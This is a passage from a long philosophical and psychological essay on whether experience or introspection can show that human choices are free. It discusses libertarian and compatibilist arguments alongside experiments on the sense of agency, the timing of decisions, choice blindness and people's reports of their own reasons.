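Many compatibilists could accept her experience and agree that her choice was undetermined and free, while holding that it could have been just as free if it had been determined. Even if her experience shows that this choice was undetermined, it doesn't show that every free choice must be, just as tasting salt in a soup doesn't show that all soup must contain salt.

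Capes directs this point at an argument that Deery attributes to several libertarians. They assume that the experience of freedom is accurate unless something shows otherwise, and they say that it presents people as having an unconditional ability to do otherwise. They claim that the experience could be accurate only if libertarianism were true. Capes rejects that last step. The experience could be accurate only if people had this ability, but libertarianism also says that nobody could be free without it. This additional claim is about what freedom is, and it needs philosophical argument.

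He thinks the experience can still be useful to libertarians. An apple must have a certain genetic structure, which nobody can see, but seeing an apple on the table still justifies the belief that an apple is there. In the same way, he thinks, an experience of acting freely can support the belief that one acted freely, even if some requirements of freedom never show up in the experience.

But the comparison leaves out the fact that botanists have examined plenty of apples and found that fruit which looks like an apple usually has an apple's genes. If they had never been able to check, and half of them suspected that most of the fruit in the shops was a perfect imitation, looking like an apple would be much weaker evidence of being one. Libertarians have no similar findings connecting the feeling of freedom with indeterminism. The comparison suits compatibilists better, since some of what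 they require for freedom, such as responsiveness to reasons, can be tested by changing the reasons and watching what people do.

### Belief in freedom as a starting assumption

Even if introspection does not justify the belief that people are free, something else might. O'Connor is a libertarian who describes his own decisions as undetermined, but he does not want the case for freedom to lean heavily on such descriptions. O'Connor (2019), in *How Do We Know That We Are Free?*, lists four things that would have to be true if experience were what justified the belief:

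- People in all cultures have the experience of freedom.
- The belief comes from the experience, and not the other way round.
- Deliberate choices reliably cause the experience or include it.
- People believe that others are free because they take others to have similar experiences.

He doesn't think anyone has seriously undermined these assumptions, but he finds them much less evident than the corresponding assumptions about the senses. As some evidence for the first assumption, he cites a 2010 study in which Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia. They asked people what they believed about determinism and moral responsibility, not what it felt like to choose, so the results could have been the same even if the experience varied a good deal from place to place.

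O'Connor proposes instead that people are entitled to believe in freedom without first having evidence, as long as nothing defeats the belief. He compares it to the belief that the physical world follows regular causal patterns, which people don't wait to prove before they start investigating things. People also treat one another as free agents from an early age, and O'Connor doubts that they first infer their freedom from how choosing feels. He allows that the feeling may help to trigger the belief as a child develops.

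Guillon pointed out to O'Connor that even if the student believes people often act freely, she cannot conclude from this that she acted freely at seven o'clock. O'Connor suggests that people fill this gap by noticing the circumstances, especially their own uncertainty about which alternative to take. But noticing that uncertainty relies on introspection again, and someone whose actions are determined could be just as uncertain, as most people in the button study recognised.

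The main objection to O'Connor is that a libertarian who takes freedom for granted also takes a stand on unanswered scientific questions. If people are free in the libertarian's sense, no deterministic theory of human choice can be correct. The compatibilist John Martin Fischer considers it a virtue of his own view that it does not leave our freedom "held hostage to views in physics". It would be strange if someone who had never studied the brain were entitled to rule out a theory of how it works.

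O'Connor replies that everyone makes assumptions before the scientific evidence is in, such as that memory is generally reliable. He says that libertarians are "simply betting against" deterministic theories, not forbidding them. He accepts that they could lose the bet, since neuroscientists might one day monitor a deliberating brain closely enough to find significant evidence that it works almost deterministically. In that case he would revise his ideas of freedom and responsibility, but he would not abandon moral practice.

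Memory is a special case, however, because nobody could investigate anything without relying on it. O'Connor thinks that something similar is true of conscious agency. If scientists' conscious purposes and beliefs did not guide what they did in the laboratory, we would have reason to doubt their results. But he concedes that this argument does not extend to undetermined choice. A chemist can learn from an experiment even if the past had settled that she would run it. So there is a good case for assuming from the start that what people think affects what they do, which compatibilists also believe. The belief that people have an unconditional ability to do otherwise needs further defence. It is not enough that people find this belief natural, because for a long time they also found it natural to believe that the earth stood still.

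### From "ought" to "can"

Kant held that if a person ought to do something, they can do it. Maher used this principle to argue for free will. In his example, a dishonest company director is working out how to swindle several hundred poor people and knows he ought to stop.

1. The director ought to abandon his plan.
2. If he ought to abandon it, he can.
3. So he can abandon it, although in fact he will carry it out.

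This argument does not depend on what the director feels. It would apply to him even if he felt that he could not stop. Maher thought the existence of moral obligation was at least as certain as the uniformity of nature, which physicists take for granted.

A compatibilist can accept the argument and take "can" to mean only a conditional ability, as John Hospers did with "could" in *Determinism and Freedom*. This is the main objection, and it also applied to the man who did not visit his sister in hospital. Step 2 is most plausible when "can" has this meaning. A man on a beach with no boat has no duty to row out to a drowning swimmer, because he would fail to reach her however much he wanted to help. The director's case is different because he would stop if he chose to.

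Libertarians say that a conditional ability is not enough. Roderick Chisholm, writing in the same volume, raised a difficulty much like the regress about choosing to choose. If someone says that the director would have stopped had he reflected longer, we can ask whether he could have reflected longer. But if "can" has to mean an unconditional ability, step 2 means that nobody ever has a duty to do what the past has settled they will not do. Compatibilists deny this, so step 2 is no longer something that nearly everyone accepts.

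People do not usually find out what they can do by thinking about what they ought to do. Suppose a man has promised to repay his brother £100 on Friday and is not sure if he still has the money. He won't find out by reminding himself that he ought to pay. If he finds his account empty, he will have to give up either the belief that he ought to pay on Friday or the principle that "ought" implies "can". Similarly, evidence that the director could not have stopped would be evidence against one of Maher's premises.

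Van Inwagen rejects introspection but defends free will by reflecting on morality, and Guillon thinks this is inconsistent. It does look awkward, because van Inwagen's objection to introspection was that people could not use it to find out whether they had Martian devices in their heads, and they do not seem able to find that out by thinking about morality either.

Van Inwagen is surer that people are sometimes morally responsible than he is that free will is incompatible with determinism. He says that if scientists established determinism, he would keep his belief in responsibility and give up incompatibilism. O'Connor objects that the discovery should make him somewhat less sure of all his premises, because it would show that at least one was false without showing which. O'Connor also warns against being as sure of a conclusion as of one of the premises supporting it. Someone who is 90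 per cent sure of one premise and 80 per cent sure of the other, and who has no other reason to believe the conclusion, should be only about 70 per cent sure of it.

A firm belief in responsibility may settle little, as Chisholm's position in 1958 shows. He considered an argument with three premises: people are responsible only for choices they could have avoided, they cannot avoid a choice if the conditions make any other impossible, and every event, including every choice, happens under such conditions. It follows that nobody is responsible for any choice. Chisholm felt certain that this conclusion was false, and so that at least one premise was false, but none of the alternatives philosophers had proposed satisfied him. Many libertarians would say that some choices do not happen under such conditions, but he thought that those choices would just happen, and that people would not be responsible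 for them either.

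## How the sense of having chosen is produced

When the student said no into the phone, it seemed to her that she was the one choosing and that she had chosen before she spoke. Both beliefs seem much harder to doubt than the belief that she could have said yes. But psychologists have found ways to make people wrong about whether they did something and when they decided to do it, which suggests that people partly infer these things.

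*The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Debener and colleagues, 2018) defines the *sense of agency* as the experience of initiating and controlling an action. This differs from the feeling of freedom. A man who signs a confession at gunpoint may feel that he has no other option, but he still feels that he is the one moving the pen.

### Wegner's theory

The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, imagine someone looking at a tree on a windless day. She thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. She looks away, looks back and has the same thought, and the branch moves again. They expect she would start to feel she was moving it. They think people come to feel that they move their own arms in the same way. A person has a thought about what her arm will do, the arm does it, and she concludes that the thought moved the arm.

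On this theory, people feel that they willed an action when three conditions hold:

- *Priority*: The thought comes shortly before the action. A woman who thinks of pouring soup over her boss's head, forgets about it and does it days later would probably not feel that she had willed it.
- *Consistency*: The thought fits the action. Someone who thinks about the branch and then sees a chicken fall over does not feel that she did that.
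- *Exclusivity*: No other cause is apparent. The feeling disappears if a lumberjack is moving the branch.

Nahmias (2005) describes Wegner as proposing an unconscious inferential mechanism. Wegner therefore treats "I did that" much as Mill treated "I can do that", as a conclusion that people reach without noticing and mistake for an observation.

A thought can meet all three conditions without causing anything. A barometer falls before a storm, but falling air pressure causes both. Wegner and Wheatley think unconscious processes may likewise have produced both the student's thought of declining and her "no". They are right that the feeling cannot rule this out. They also say that the real causes of human action are unconscious, but this does not follow, because someone can infer a cause correctly.

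There is also some evidence that conscious plans affect what people do. *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon* cites research by Peter Gollwitzer on women who had committed to examining their breasts within the next month. Researchers asked some of them to write down when and where they would do it. All of these women did the examination at the time and place they had written down, while only 53 per cent of the others did it. Because the women's actions matched their plans, it is simpler to suppose that the plans made a difference than that the request worked unconsciously and the written plan was a by-product.

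### The jointly moved pointer

Wegner and Wheatley tested the priority condition on 51 students. Each sat across a small table from an accomplice posing as another student. Both put their fingertips on a board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small objects. After about 30 seconds the student heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

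The student also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. The accomplice heard secret instructions instead. On four trials, the instructions were to move the cursor to a particular object, such as a swan, and stop there. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, the accomplice let the student decide where to stop.

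Students gave the forced stops an average rating of 52. According to Shepherd's *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2015), the average was 44 when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and 60 when it came 5 seconds before. It was also lower when the word came just after the stop. Stops the students made themselves averaged 56, so a well-timed word made them feel they had intended a forced stop about as much as one of their own.

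The word might have led students to help push the cursor to the swan. To check, Wegner and Wheatley looked at the trials in which the accomplice did not interfere. Students stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from an object when they had just heard its name, and 7.83 centimetres away when they had heard the name of something not in the picture. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

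The experiment is famous, but it produced little usable data. The accomplice often failed to force the right stop, so each of the four timings had only 27 to 40 usable ratings, and only eight students gave usable ratings for all four timings.

The scale is also a problem, because students had no way to answer "my partner did it." Even their own stops scored only slightly above the middle. Two people were always holding the board, and the student was planning to stop somewhere during the music anyway. In interviews afterwards, students said they had often searched for the objects they heard named. A student who was looking for the swan and felt the board come to rest on it could honestly say that she had partly intended the stop. She would be wrong about how much her partner contributed, but not necessarily about what she had intended. *Conscious intention* describes the study as appearing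 to show that people can think they intended something they did not, but the study may show only that people can misjudge how much someone else contributed.

Wegner and two other colleagues tried a different method in 2004. People sat facing a mirror with their arms at their sides while someone else put gloved hands through the armholes of their smock and made gestures. Participants who heard an instruction for each gesture, such as to wave hello, rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. Even 3.00 is below the middle of the scale, and the participants knew the arms were not theirs. Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005) also found that people feel more responsible for an effect if something has just made them think of it. These results support the theory, but neither study repeated the pointer experiment, and Wegner worked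 on both.

People can also make the opposite mistake and attribute their own actions to someone else. Wegner and a colleague asked students to press "yes" or "no" keys on behalf of an accomplice whose fingers rested on theirs, supposedly by sensing the accomplice's muscle movements. The questions were easy, and only the students could hear them. They got 87 per cent right, which they could only have done from their own knowledge, but they gave the accomplice 37 per cent of the credit.

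Shepherd compares such errors to visual illusions. Visual experience is easy to distort in many ways, but it is generally accurate. Wegner also saw a use for the experience of willing. In a passage quoted in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, he says that it alerts people to actions "likely to be the result of one's own agency."

### Comparing a movement with its prediction

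A rival account starts from how the brain controls movement. Suppose the student reaches for her phone.

1. Her brain sends a motor command to her arm.
2. It uses a copy of the command to predict how the movement will look and feel.
3. Her arm moves, and signals come back from her eyes, skin, muscles and joints.
4. Her brain compares these signals with the prediction.
5. If they match, she feels that she moved her arm. If they do not, she feels that something else moved it or interfered.

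The *comparator model* helps explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves. In 1999 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had people move a robot with one hand while a second robot copied the movement and stroked their other palm. The stroking tickled more when the researchers delayed it by up to a fifth of a second. People were still producing the touch, but it no longer came when their brains had predicted it.

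Further evidence comes from a 1989 study, cited by Wegner and Wheatley, in which Christopher Frith and John Done tested patients with schizophrenia who felt that outside forces controlled their actions. In a video game, these patients were worse than other patients at correcting their own errors when they could not see the results. The comparator model can explain both problems if these patients' brains predict their movements badly.

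The model does not easily explain the mirror study, because participants had sent no commands to the arms they saw moving. Wegner's theory does not easily explain the tickling result, because a touch that feels weaker is not much like a conclusion drawn afterwards. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, calls for models that combine the two approaches. Shepherd says the best current models already do something like this, with the brain weighing several cues, including motor commands, expectations and what the person sees.

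Some of these cues are private. The student's flatmate can see her arm move and that nobody pushed it, but he has no access to the motor command, the prediction or the feeling in her muscles. He also does not know what she was thinking just before she moved, so she has information he lacks even if Wegner is right. But she is not aware of the command or the comparison, only of their result. And on Wegner's theory, she judges whether her thought caused the movement the same way he would if she told him what she had been thinking.

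The comparator model explains the sense of having moved better than the sense of having *chosen*. Wegner and Wheatley point out that people also have a sense of willing purely mental acts, such as concentrating, which produce no movement to compare with a prediction. Similarly, the student may have decided to stay in before she said anything, when there was not yet a movement to compare.

Even when there is a movement, matching it to a command does not reveal what caused the command. In 1992 Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues had people choose which index finger to move while applying magnetic pulses to the motor area of their brains. The pulses biased the choice, especially when people responded quickly, but people still felt they were choosing voluntarily. The comparator model would predict this, since their own brains had sent the command. However, Wegner and Wheatley note that the researchers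 did not report in detail how they assessed the feeling.

### Choosing a circle before it turns red

In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice* (2016), Adam Bear and Paul Bloom showed people five white circles and asked them to pick one in their heads before one turned red. A computer chose the red circle at random and changed its colour after 50 to 1,000 milliseconds. People then said whether they had picked that circle, picked a different one or run out of time.

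People who really pick a circle before the computer turns one red should match the computer's choice on about one trial in five. But Bear reports in Scientific American's *What Neuroscience Says about Free Will* that when the circle turned red especially quickly, people claimed a match on more than 30 per cent of the trials on which they said they had had time to choose. At long delays the figure fell to nearly 20 per cent.

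Bear and Bloom propose that the colour change can influence a person slightly before she becomes aware of it. Sometimes she is still choosing when a circle turns red. The change draws her to that circle, and she finishes choosing before she consciously sees the red, so it seems to her that she chose first.

This need not happen often. If the red circle determined some choices and the rest matched it only by chance, it would need to determine only one choice in eight to produce a match rate of 30 per cent (0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.30).

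Another possible explanation is that people who were unsure what they had picked answered "yes" or "no" at random, which would have pushed the rate from 20 towards 50 per cent. To rule this out, Bear and Bloom ran a second experiment in which people picked one of two coloured circles. A third circle then appeared in one of the two colours, so random answers would give a rate of 50 per cent. Why Evolution Is True's *Bear and Bloom* (2016) reports that people claimed a match up to 63 per cent of the time at short delays.

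A general preference for saying "yes" should affect all delays equally. People might lean towards "yes" only when they are unsure, which would happen more often at short delays. But Bear says that even people who were highly confident of their choice showed the effect.

Bear and Bloom accept that the error could lie in memory. A person might experience her choice at the right time, after the red appears, but remember it as having come earlier. Or she might pick a different circle in time and then misremember which one. Why Evolution Is True treats misperceiving the time of a choice and misremembering it as much the same. The difference matters for introspection, because someone can be right about what is in her mind now and misremember it half a second later.

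In *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested whether the red circle works by attracting attention. They showed 25 people two white circles and changed the colour of both at once, so that neither stood out. The effect almost disappeared. In a second experiment, they also flashed white bars beside one circle as the colours changed, and the effect returned when the bars marked the red circle.

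When the bars marked the other circle, people were no less likely to report choosing red at short delays, although they should have been. Shen and colleagues suggest that the question about red also drew attention to the red circle and cancelled the effect of the bars, but they did not test this.

The first experiment by Shen and colleagues also bears on a simpler explanation, that people discard their misses. Suppose someone makes a hasty pick on each of 100 fast trials, and 20 of her picks turn red by luck. She counts all 20, but on 35 of the other 80 she decides that she did not have time to choose. She would then report a match on 20 of the remaining 65 trials, or 31 per cent, even though the red circle did not influence any of her picks. In the experiment, people discarded 38 per cent of the fastest trials and had the same opportunity to discard misses, but they did not report red unusually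 often. A wish to discard misses is therefore probably not the whole explanation. A sudden change elsewhere on the screen might still interrupt an unfinished choice, which would also remove more misses than matches.

Mizuhara, Muto and Nittono (2019), in *A reexamination of postdiction within a free-choice task*, found a similar effect at delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds but not at 17. Bear's follow-up, described in *Researchers find a fine timeline between delusion and reality* (2017), found that people prone to delusion-like beliefs were more likely to say they had predicted correctly, even when the delay was longer than 250 milliseconds. They would normally have finished choosing by then, so *Postdiction in Visual Awareness and Intrinsic Religiosity* suggests that errors at these longer delays may come from failures of working memory.

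Bear allows that the illusion may affect only choices that people make quickly and without much thought. The student thought about her chapters for much longer than a quarter of a second.

### Reporting the moment of decision

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to use a clock to note when they first felt the urge. People reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before they moved. But a slow change in the brain's electrical activity, called the *readiness potential*, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain had started preparing the movement, or had even decided on it, about 350 milliseconds before people were aware of wanting to move.

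Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different interpretation in 2012, which Shepherd describes. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and when people have no reason to move at one moment instead of another, they move when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Averaging the recordings made just before each movement will show rising activity, because the average includes only times when the activity reached the threshold. On this view, the decision occurs when the activity crosses the threshold, at about the time people say they felt the urge, so their reports may be fairly accurate. Schurger and three colleagues reviewed the later evidence in 2021 and again questioned the traditional interpretation.

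Other experiments suggest that people partly infer when they decided. In William Banks and Eve Isham's *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, people heard a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after they acted, which made the action seem later than it was. The later the beep, the later they said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, they placed the decision after their muscles had started to move. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a study in which magnetic stimulation of the brain 200 milliseconds after a movement made people report an earlier intention. The beeps and the stimulation came too late to change when people decided, so they must have affected the reports.

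The sense of having chosen probably depends only partly on inference from the visible movement. When Banks and Isham showed people their own hand on video delayed by 120 milliseconds, the reported time of decision moved by only 44 milliseconds. If people had relied entirely on what they saw, it should have moved by the full 120.

### What these errors leave open

People can be wrong about whether they did something even when more than one outcome was possible. If the accomplice had used a truly random device to choose between the swan and the car, the student could still have thought that she had stopped the cursor herself, although nothing had determined in advance where it would go. Similarly, Bear and Bloom's red circle influenced some choices, but even at short delays people said they had picked a different circle on more than half of the trials that counted. The red circle's influence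 on some people does not show that any of them were unable to pick another.

To show that someone had no alternative, researchers would need to find something that determined the choice. Fischborn thinks neuroscience could in principle do this by finding a pattern of brain activity that always leads to a particular decision. Libet's experiment could not, because he analysed only recordings that ended in a movement, so he would have missed any readiness potential that did not lead to one. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain activity to predict which of two buttons people would press, about seven seconds before they reported deciding, but the predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time. As Fischborn points out, the same activity must sometimes have come before the opposite choice.

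These experiments could threaten free will in another way. If the student's thoughts never affected what she did, many philosophers would deny that she was the source of her actions, however many options she had. But evidence that people sometimes misjudge their influence doesn't show that they never have any.

Even if the student were right that she made the decision and right about when, that would not show that she had an alternative either. Suppose a perfect brain scanner confirmed that she decided at three seconds past seven, that thinking about the exam led her to decline, and that nobody interfered. All of this could be true even if the distant past had settled her answer. Her brain would still have predicted the sound of her "no", and the prediction would have matched what she heard.

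## Errors in reporting why one chose

The student may be right that she chose, and about when, but wrong about why. If her flatmate asks why she stayed in, she will say without having to work it out that she had two chapters to read, and she would be surprised if he doubted it. But suppose she follows the rule from earlier and stays in whenever she is tired. Then the chapters were on her mind, but she would have gone out and left them unread if she had been rested.

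### Explaining oneself as an observer would

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no introspective access to the processes that produce their choices. When asked why they chose something, people work out what would plausibly lead someone to choose it and give that as their reason. For example, a man may say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and has checked his own memory only to make sure that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

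Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows better than any observer what she is attending to, feeling or planning. In their view, the student can know that she thought about the chapters, but she cannot observe that thought making her decline. Schopenhauer had said much the same about motives, and Nisbett and Wilson tried to show it by experiment.

In their best-known study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected it, nearly everyone said no.

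In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled how often students gave the target words they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. Even these reports may not show awareness, because for at least one of the eight target words, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pairs had probably influenced.

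People also reported influences that were not there. Some students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Others read the same passage without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

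### Participants compared with observers

If people explain their judgements by applying common theories, an observer who knows the same theories should explain them just as well. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied whether the file described her as attractive, whether it described excellent academic results, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants made four judgements about the applicant and then said how each of the five factors had affected each judgement.

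Observers never saw the file. They answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her. The researchers found the actual effects by comparing the average judgements of participants who had read different versions of the file.

| Judgement | Correlation between participants' and observers' reports | Correlation between participants' reports and actual effects |
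|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Participants were very accurate about what had affected their judgement of intelligence, but so were the observers, with a correlation of 0.98. Neither group was accurate about the other three judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the spilled coffee greatly influenced how flexible participants thought the applicant was, but they did not realise it.

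Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This is a fair test of privileged access, and one could apply it to the student by asking whether she explains her evening more accurately than her flatmate does.

But participants can agree with observers without using the observers' method. Two people may agree about the time because one has looked at her watch and the other has heard the church clock. Similarly, participants could have introspected correctly about intelligence while observers reached the same answer by theory. Agreement on a wrong answer is stronger evidence of a shared method, because two people who both think it is an hour earlier than it is have probably relied on the same slow clock. The three inaccurate judgements therefore matter most in deciding whether participants used the observers' method.

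Each correlation in the table is calculated from only five points, one for each thing the researchers varied. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.91. The accuracy figures for these judgements therefore cannot establish that participants had no idea what had influenced them.

### Objections to the 1977 studies

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

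The researchers also asked a question that the women could not answer by introspection alone. The researchers could compare two groups who had read different versions of the file, but each woman had read only one. To say how much the coffee had changed her judgement, she had to know what she would have thought of the same applicant without it. She had no such judgement to introspect, so she had to imagine one.

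In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argued that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that their new data did not hold up under an analysis of *demand characteristics*, meaning cues from which participants guess what the experimenter expects. When an interviewer asks whether a passage about a messy crib increased a story's impact, participants may naturally suppose that it should have. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged this possibility, and also that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also said that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

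Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, found that the stocking study fails at least one of their criteria for a good test of awareness. One difficulty is that position may have affected the shoppers' choices only indirectly. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers hold off choosing early in case something better comes along. If so, a woman may have handled the last pair, thought its knit the finest, and chosen it for that reason. She was wrong about the knit and did not know why it had seemed finest, but she may have been right that this impression led her to choose it.

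*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues more generally that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This argument supports the student's report if she says, "I thought about the chapters and decided to stay in," but less so if she says she stayed in *because* of the chapters, since that is a claim about a cause.

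The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the most useful reply, in a 1980 article and a 1984 book on verbal reports. They held that people can accurately report what they are attending to if researchers ask at the time or very soon afterwards. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head can say "six fours are twenty-four" as she goes. But she may never have thought about why she began with the units, in which case she will have to make up an answer from general knowledge if a researcher asks her later.

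Many of the questions in 1977 were about causes that people had probably not been thinking about, though the interviewers often asked promptly. Promptness also matters. In 1989, Edward Russo and two colleagues checked reports given after a task and found substantial forgetting or invention in every task they used.

On this account, the student would have done best to think aloud at seven o'clock. A recording might include her saying "two whole chapters" and then "God, I'm tired." That would be good evidence that both thoughts occurred to her, better than her memory the next morning. But it would not show which thought, if either, led to her choice.

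### Reasons for choices nobody made

In most of these studies, it is hard to prove any particular person's explanation false. A student may really have said "Tide" because her mother used it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to get people to explain choices they had not made (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). Hall, Johansson and colleagues later presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought many people cited but nobody was carrying forward (*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, 2006).

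Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. They had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose. On six of the trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen.

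Johansson and colleagues found that people noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Those who didn't notice explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. One man said he preferred blondes, though he had chosen a dark-haired woman. Another said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

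The researchers also compared people's explanations of swapped choices with those of real ones, and found no differences in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed that people had missed the swaps and were not just too polite to mention them. In a later experiment, described in Vogel's doctoral thesis, people still missed false feedback even after being told to look out for it.

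The man who mentioned earrings cannot have been describing what had attracted him to the woman he picked, but he may have been describing what he now liked about the woman in the photograph he was holding. Some philosophers think that the swap often changes a person's preference without their noticing, so that the reasons they give explain the new preference but not the old one. That would make the man's error smaller, but it would still be an error, because he was asked why he had chosen as he did a few seconds before.

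The result shows that people can explain a choice they did not make as convincingly as one they did, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that they remember their reasons. It does not show that people invent their reasons when nobody has swapped the pictures, and a woman who is holding the picture she chose may be right that she chose it for the smile.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment but had an expert interviewer help people describe how they had made some of their choices. By their figures, people missed the swap in 79.6 per cent of cases in the original experiment and in 20 per cent when they had this help. They conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

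Their result is good evidence that the ordinary failure rate is not a fixed limit. It is less clear that the guided descriptions accurately reported why people chose. Anyone who spends several minutes describing a choice is likely to remember the face better, which is enough to detect a swap. But someone could remember which face they picked and still be wrong about what attracted them to it.

Some striking examples of invented reasons come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw, which only his left hemisphere could see, and a snowy scene, which only his right hemisphere could see. He then picked matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not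 seen the snow, yet he explained at once that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga proposed that an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere makes sense of whatever a person does, and NEJM, the medical publisher, linked this idea to the swapped photographs. The patient's case shows how smoothly someone can confabulate, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

### Comparing reported reasons with many choices

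In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary kind of decision. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much they had cared about each feature. To check these reports, the researchers had to find out how much each feature had actually affected their choices.

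In a simplified case, each home has a score from 0 to 1 on each of two features. A home's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature. The person tends to choose the home with the higher total.

| | Size | Kitchen | Total if size counts 0.75 and kitchen 0.20 | Total if size counts 0.30 and kitchen 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
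| Home B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.63 |

If a woman chooses Home A, her choice is evidence for the first set of weights, and how strong that evidence is depends on how consistent she is. A common formula puts the probability of choosing A at 1/(1 + e^(−k(A − B))), where A and B are the two totals and *k* is larger for more consistent people. If *k* is 10, she would choose A about 91 per cent of the time under the first set of weights and 6 per cent under the second, so her choice favours the first by about 14 to one. A single choice leaves many other sets of weights possible, but with 100 choices a computer can search for the weights that make all her answers most probable.

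Morris and colleagues also allowed for people who take shortcuts, such as looking at only one feature or counting every feature they care about equally. Only 40 per cent of their participants weighed all the features in full, though earlier studies had assumed that everyone did. The researchers tested their method on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights.

For each person, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine weights the person reported and the nine estimated from their choices. It averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. The average was 0.57 in a third study, in which people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report. Excluding these people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and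 0.82. People described their method less accurately. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

These people may have worked out their weights by remembering their choices. To test this, the researchers showed each new observer all of one original participant's choices, and paid the observers according to how accurately they described that participant's weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the original participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though nobody had paid the original participants for accuracy. By Nisbett and Wilson's own test, the participants had some information about their weights that the observers lacked.

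People may report the reasons for their choices more accurately than observers do without relying on introspection. A woman choosing a home, for example, may have known before she began that she hates small kitchens. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were describing. They accept that these findings do not rule out that explanation.

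The task also made accurate reporting easier than it was in the stocking study. The researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and all nine features were on the screen, so nobody had to discover an influence they had not thought of. A person could perfectly report the weights she gave to size and kitchen quality without knowing that she also favoured whichever home appeared on the right.

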